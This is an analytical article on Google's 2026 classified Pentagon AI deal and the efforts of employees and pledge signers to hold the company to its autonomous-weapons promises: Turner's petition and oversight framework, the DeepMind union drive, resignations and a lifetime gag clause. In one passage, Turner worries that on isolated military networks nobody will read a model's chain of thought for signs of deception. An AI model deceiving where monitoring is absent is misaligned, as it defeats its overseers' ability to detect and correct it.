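Google's leaders don't seem to have publicly cited fear of the Trump administration as a reason. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said in an April 2025 interview that Turner quotes that he was "very disappointed" that Google had gone back on its promise about military AI. He speculated that Google worried the administration would treat it badly if it wouldn't make weapons, but stressed that he had no inside information. The government's treatment of Anthropic ten months later made such a worry look more reasonable. Pressure would arguably be a better excuse than the ones Hassabis gives, because a company that gives in to a threat can still admit that it acted against its principles.

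Business came up once, when Hassabis told Perrigo that working with governments also allows Google to work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. He didn't explain the connection, but banks may well be reassured by a supplier that has passed a government's security checks. That's a sensible commercial reason to sell to governments, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to sell to armies, or to do so without firm limits.

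Hassabis also often stresses how little any one company controls. In a discussion that Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April, he said that in the effort to develop AGI safely, "we're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. That is true and helps explain why he wants international cooperation. But Google didn't need anyone else's agreement to turn down the contract it signed twelve days after the article appeared.

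### Hassabis on lethal autonomous weapons

"I've been on record saying I don't think we should have lethal autonomous weapons," Hassabis told Axios in February 2025, but he added that some countries are building them and "that's just a reality". Axios didn't report whether he meant that democracies need defenses against such weapons or that they will need some of their own.

He was also giving an opinion about which weapons should exist, whereas the 2018 pledge is a promise about what its signers will do. Someone could sincerely wish that nobody had autonomous weapons and still help to build them because a rival was doing so, but the pledge's signers promised not to help even then.

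Hassabis doesn't appear to have mentioned the pledge by name in any public defense of Google's military work. It isn't mentioned in his published interviews with Axios and Perrigo. He also doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he thinks the classified agreement is consistent with the pledge.

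## What have employees and signers done to hold Google to the promises?

Employees have won almost nothing on military contracts. Since 2024 they have sent letters, drafted contract terms, backed Anthropic in court, started forming a union and resigned. Google signed the classified agreement anyway, and there is no public sign that these efforts changed the agreement's terms. A court brief that Jeff Dean signed reportedly made some Pentagon officials warier of Google. After an engineer resigned in October 2026, Google said it would no longer hold people who leave its UK offices to a lifetime ban on criticism. DeepMind's London staff will soon vote on union recognition, but a win probably wouldn't oblige Google to negotiate over whom it sells to.

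### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, wrote to their leaders on 16 May 2024, according to TIME. They asked DeepMind to cut off military users, investigate reports that militaries and arms makers were Google Cloud customers, and create a new body to keep its technology away from military clients. These requests came close to asking for the 2014 condition back. That condition never had an enforcer, and the new body could have been one, although Google could have abolished any body it had appointed itself.

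The signers wrote that their letter wasn't about the geopolitics of any particular conflict. But they linked to reporting on Google's work for Israel's Ministry of Defense, and complained that Google's usual statement about Project Nimbus didn't deny that its technology enabled violence. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant. Google repeated the statement to the magazine and said it followed its AI Principles.

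The signers had based their case on those principles, which at the time banned weapons but allowed sales to armies, so Google could easily answer that it was following its own rules. In June, Ibrahim gave staff her assurance about weaponry and mass surveillance. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

### The petition to Jeff Dean

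Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He turned to military AI when the Pentagon began pressing suppliers to allow any lawful use of their AI.

Turner doubted that mass petitions would work, because Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement. He thought the company could withstand losing 100 ordinary engineers, but not the few people Gemini depended on. Dean was the obvious choice, since he co-led Gemini and had signed the 2018 pledge. Turner deliberately planned around one person because, he reasoned, if several senior people threatened to quit together, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million, and the rest would no longer know who was still with them.

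Turner organized a petition to show Dean that he had support. In late February, Turner posted a message on an internal channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organizing in large channels, so he contacted them privately. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and in Google's research teams signed within a day or two. They seem to have asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, in line with Anthropic's limits. Turner later regretted asking for so little before any negotiation had started.

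Dean met Turner for lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private, so outsiders don't know what Dean was willing to do or what he told Pichai. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have led to at least one binding limit in the contract. That's plausible, but Pichai could also have heard the threat and signed anyway.

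### The court brief

By the time of that lunch, Dean had already spoken out publicly, while Google had stayed silent. On 9 March he signed an amicus brief, a submission to a court from people who aren't parties to the case, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized it. The signers worked for Anthropic's competitors and argued that Anthropic's concerns about military use were legitimate. Eighteen were from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them.

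The brief contained no demands on Google, but it affected how the Pentagon saw the company. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some defense officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after protests in 2018. A former official said the brief reminded them of this, and some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad military use and then back out again.

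This is the best evidence that employees had any effect on the deal before Google signed it. But it comes from anonymous sources, and the hesitation can't have lasted long, since Google signed seven weeks after the brief. The brief could also have backfired, because a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has a reason to demand terms that make withdrawing harder. There's no evidence that this happened, and Hegseth was already refusing to let any vendor veto military decisions.

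Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's own name. He warned that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Google didn't file one, but Microsoft did.

### How Turner's framework would have worked

Turner expected that a vague request for a better deal would only produce a bad contract with nicer wording, so he wanted Dean to take Pichai a specific counteroffer. Turner used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules.

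The contract limits would have required human control over attacks and ruled out untargeted profiling, meaning using AI to draw conclusions about people who aren't under investigation. Turner cared more about profiling than about surveillance in the narrow sense, because a government that already holds the data needs only a model to work out who dislikes it. He also included audits meant to respect military secrecy.

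Google's chief scientist, Dean at the time, would have chosen the review body's seven members. If Google Cloud had wanted to sign a new classified contract, any member involved in the deal would have stepped aside, and the others could have delayed it by at most ten days. They would have advised Dean and Pichai privately, under attorney-client privilege. Google could have signed against their advice, but its AI staff would have learned of this from the yearly report. To disband the body, Google would have had to give notice and disclose any violations it hadn't yet fixed.

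So the framework gave nobody a veto and relied on making it embarrassing to overrule the reviewers. This was realistic, given that Pichai had refused to give outsiders the deciding vote over DeepMind. Turner also included a few provisions he expected to trade away, such as a right to take disputes to Alphabet's board.

But the embarrassment would have been fairly mild, because the report would have gone to employees up to a year late, and many of them had contracts that forbade them to criticize the company.

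The framework also depended heavily on one person, the chief scientist, who would appoint the reviewers. Turner accepted this because the chief scientist only needed to be reasonable for long enough to appoint them. But Dean, who held the post, left in August, and Google announced the same day that Hassabis would become Alphabet's chief scientist. Under Turner's rules, the power to choose reviewers might have passed to Hassabis, who thinks governance boards fail when it matters.

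Experts in military and surveillance law read the draft, and one called it "actually pretty good". Turner sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis chose two policy people to evaluate it, and one referred Turner to members of his team, who seemed excited but said an answer would take months. Turner replied that the Pentagon's July deadline didn't leave that much time, and he offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He still doesn't know whether anyone senior assessed the proposal before Google signed, though he acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason for the silence. He has since published a version that any company selling AI and cloud services could adopt.

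### Signers outside Google

The pledge had thousands of signers who didn't work for Google and could criticize the company without risking their jobs. Bengio had predicted in 2018 that public shame would enforce the pledge. In February 2026, just after the Pentagon had given Anthropic its ultimatum, Turner ran into Bengio at a conference in Paris and asked him to support Anthropic and oppose unregulated autonomous weapons. By Turner's account, Bengio's office later declined to make a statement and gave no reason.

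Turner also approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the pledge and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs, promised to poll its members on whether to make a statement. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote, but the association never held the poll. One reason its interim director gave him was that Anthropic had already refused to back down.

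Turner is the only source for most of this, and he was asking busy people to act within two days. That deadline doesn't explain why the association didn't reply over the following two months, when he kept asking it for private introductions to decision-makers at Google.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Turner signed their letter, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

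The 2018 letter that helped end Google's work on Maven had several thousand signers. The 2026 letter had far fewer, even though Alphabet's workforce had roughly doubled. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that current and former employees blame layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI for weakening their bargaining power. But one DeepMind researcher told her that staff had never had very direct leverage and had succeeded by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

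If that's right, how much Google stood to lose by giving in probably mattered more than the number of signatures. Google could drop Maven in 2018 without losing much, and the government didn't punish it. In 2026, Google would have risked the treatment Anthropic had just received.

Maven was also easier to oppose because it was a single project with a known purpose, and Google could end its part by not renewing the contract. Under the classified agreement, staff can't organize against a particular use because they will probably never hear of it. They also can no longer cite the weapons ban their colleagues won in 2018.

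Employees who support defense work have left much less of a public record. About the clearest evidence of their support is Bloomberg's report that several people on the drone swarm project were disappointed when Google withdrew. Employees who didn't sign a letter aren't necessarily supporters. Some may have been afraid to sign, and others, like Turner, may have wanted limits on military work rather than an end to it.

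### The union drive

On 5 May 2026, about a week after the deal, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan reports that 98% had backed the bid in a vote of CWU members at the lab. The union doesn't seem to have said how many people voted, so it's unclear how many supporters the 98% represents. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole hadn't voted.

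The organizers want to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). This would restore much of the 2014 condition for two customers. They also asked Google to bring back its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individual employees refuse work on moral grounds, all of which it could do while keeping those customers.

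A right to refuse would let an employee who signed the 2018 pledge keep her promise without losing her job if Google asked her to adapt Gemini for an autonomous weapon. It wouldn't stop a sale, because a manager could give the work to someone else.

Google turned down the request on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". An employer must negotiate on those three subjects when a union wins recognition through Britain's legal procedure, but it can refuse to negotiate on anything else.

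Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published on 1 December, that staff would vote soon on union recognition. The union would represent about 1,200 people in London and needs more votes for recognition than against. Management now argues that employees can't bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law probably doesn't require Google to bargain over this, but a recognized union could still offer something, such as accepting a smaller pay rise, in return for a right to refuse certain work. Google could reject the offer.

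The organizers have also talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes over issues like pay and working conditions. A strike meant only to end a Pentagon contract might not be protected, while one over the right to refuse would be easier to defend.

Organizers told Steinhorn that the lab has had no layoffs in years and can't easily replace its researchers. This seems to conflict with what Nolan heard about lost leverage. Perhaps Google is anxious to keep individual researchers but doubts they will act together. High turnout in the ballot would give it some reason to reconsider that doubt.

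In November Google also agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit staff at its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so Google was conceding little to the protesters.

### The people who left

Turner left in June without another job lined up. He says he would probably have stayed a few months longer if Google hadn't signed. Besides the pledge, he worried about monitoring. Safety researchers look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He argues that on an isolated military network, by default, no one trained to do this will be reading it. That objection applies even if the military uses Gemini only for harmless work.

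René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android, also resigned over the contracts in June. He said management had "lost its moral compass" and that his decision had become "unavoidable", as Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). When Turner wrote his account of the campaign, he knew of nobody else who had left because of the deal.

Dean announced his departure on 5 August, moments after Google announced its change of leadership. Sen writes that several other senior researchers left at the same time. Dean hasn't publicly connected his decision to the Pentagon. Turner, who had criticized him for staying, added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honored the pledge by leaving, whatever his reasons. Turner's view of the pledge is fair, since Dean no longer helps build the model that Google sells to the military. But a resignation puts pressure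 on a company only if its managers know what would have prevented it, and there is no public evidence that Dean told them to change the contract.

Two more researchers left in October and gave quite different reasons. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI responsibly in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes. He objected to how Google governs this work, so better oversight might have satisfied him. While still at the lab, he wrote the essay "Trust is not Governance", which Turner cites against Hassabis's case for a seat at the table. Turner called the lab "an important experiment in governance" in Transformer, and he concludes in his longer account that the experiment failed.

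Sofia Liguori, who joined in 2023 and used AI to make electricity grids more efficient, told Biddle that she couldn't stay at a company that was going to help kill people. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, her campaign started in August 2025, when she came back from maternity leave and wrote to her team about Project Nimbus. A senior manager refused to let the team discuss it at a meeting. When she posted news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language". She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

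The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. Google again pointed to its contract reviews and told the BBC that employees have channels for raising concerns. Turner and Liguori had both raised their concerns internally before they left.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

When Liguori resigned, she made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that barred researchers from disparaging the company for life. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI lab with such a strict clause. Current staff also challenged it, warning that it could silence people who saw dangers in AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

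The clause made both promises harder to enforce. Outsiders have no court or inspector to turn to, so they depend on people from inside the company to tell them when it breaks a promise. British law voids contract terms that stop workers from properly reporting crimes or dangers to health and safety. But breaking an ethical pledge isn't a crime, so an employee who reported only that might not be protected.

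In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving, Breese reports. Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires. Current employees got less, because the assurance covered only criticism made after they leave. It was also only an announcement, which a later executive could reverse. Changing the existing contracts would protect staff better, and Google was still looking into that at the start of December.
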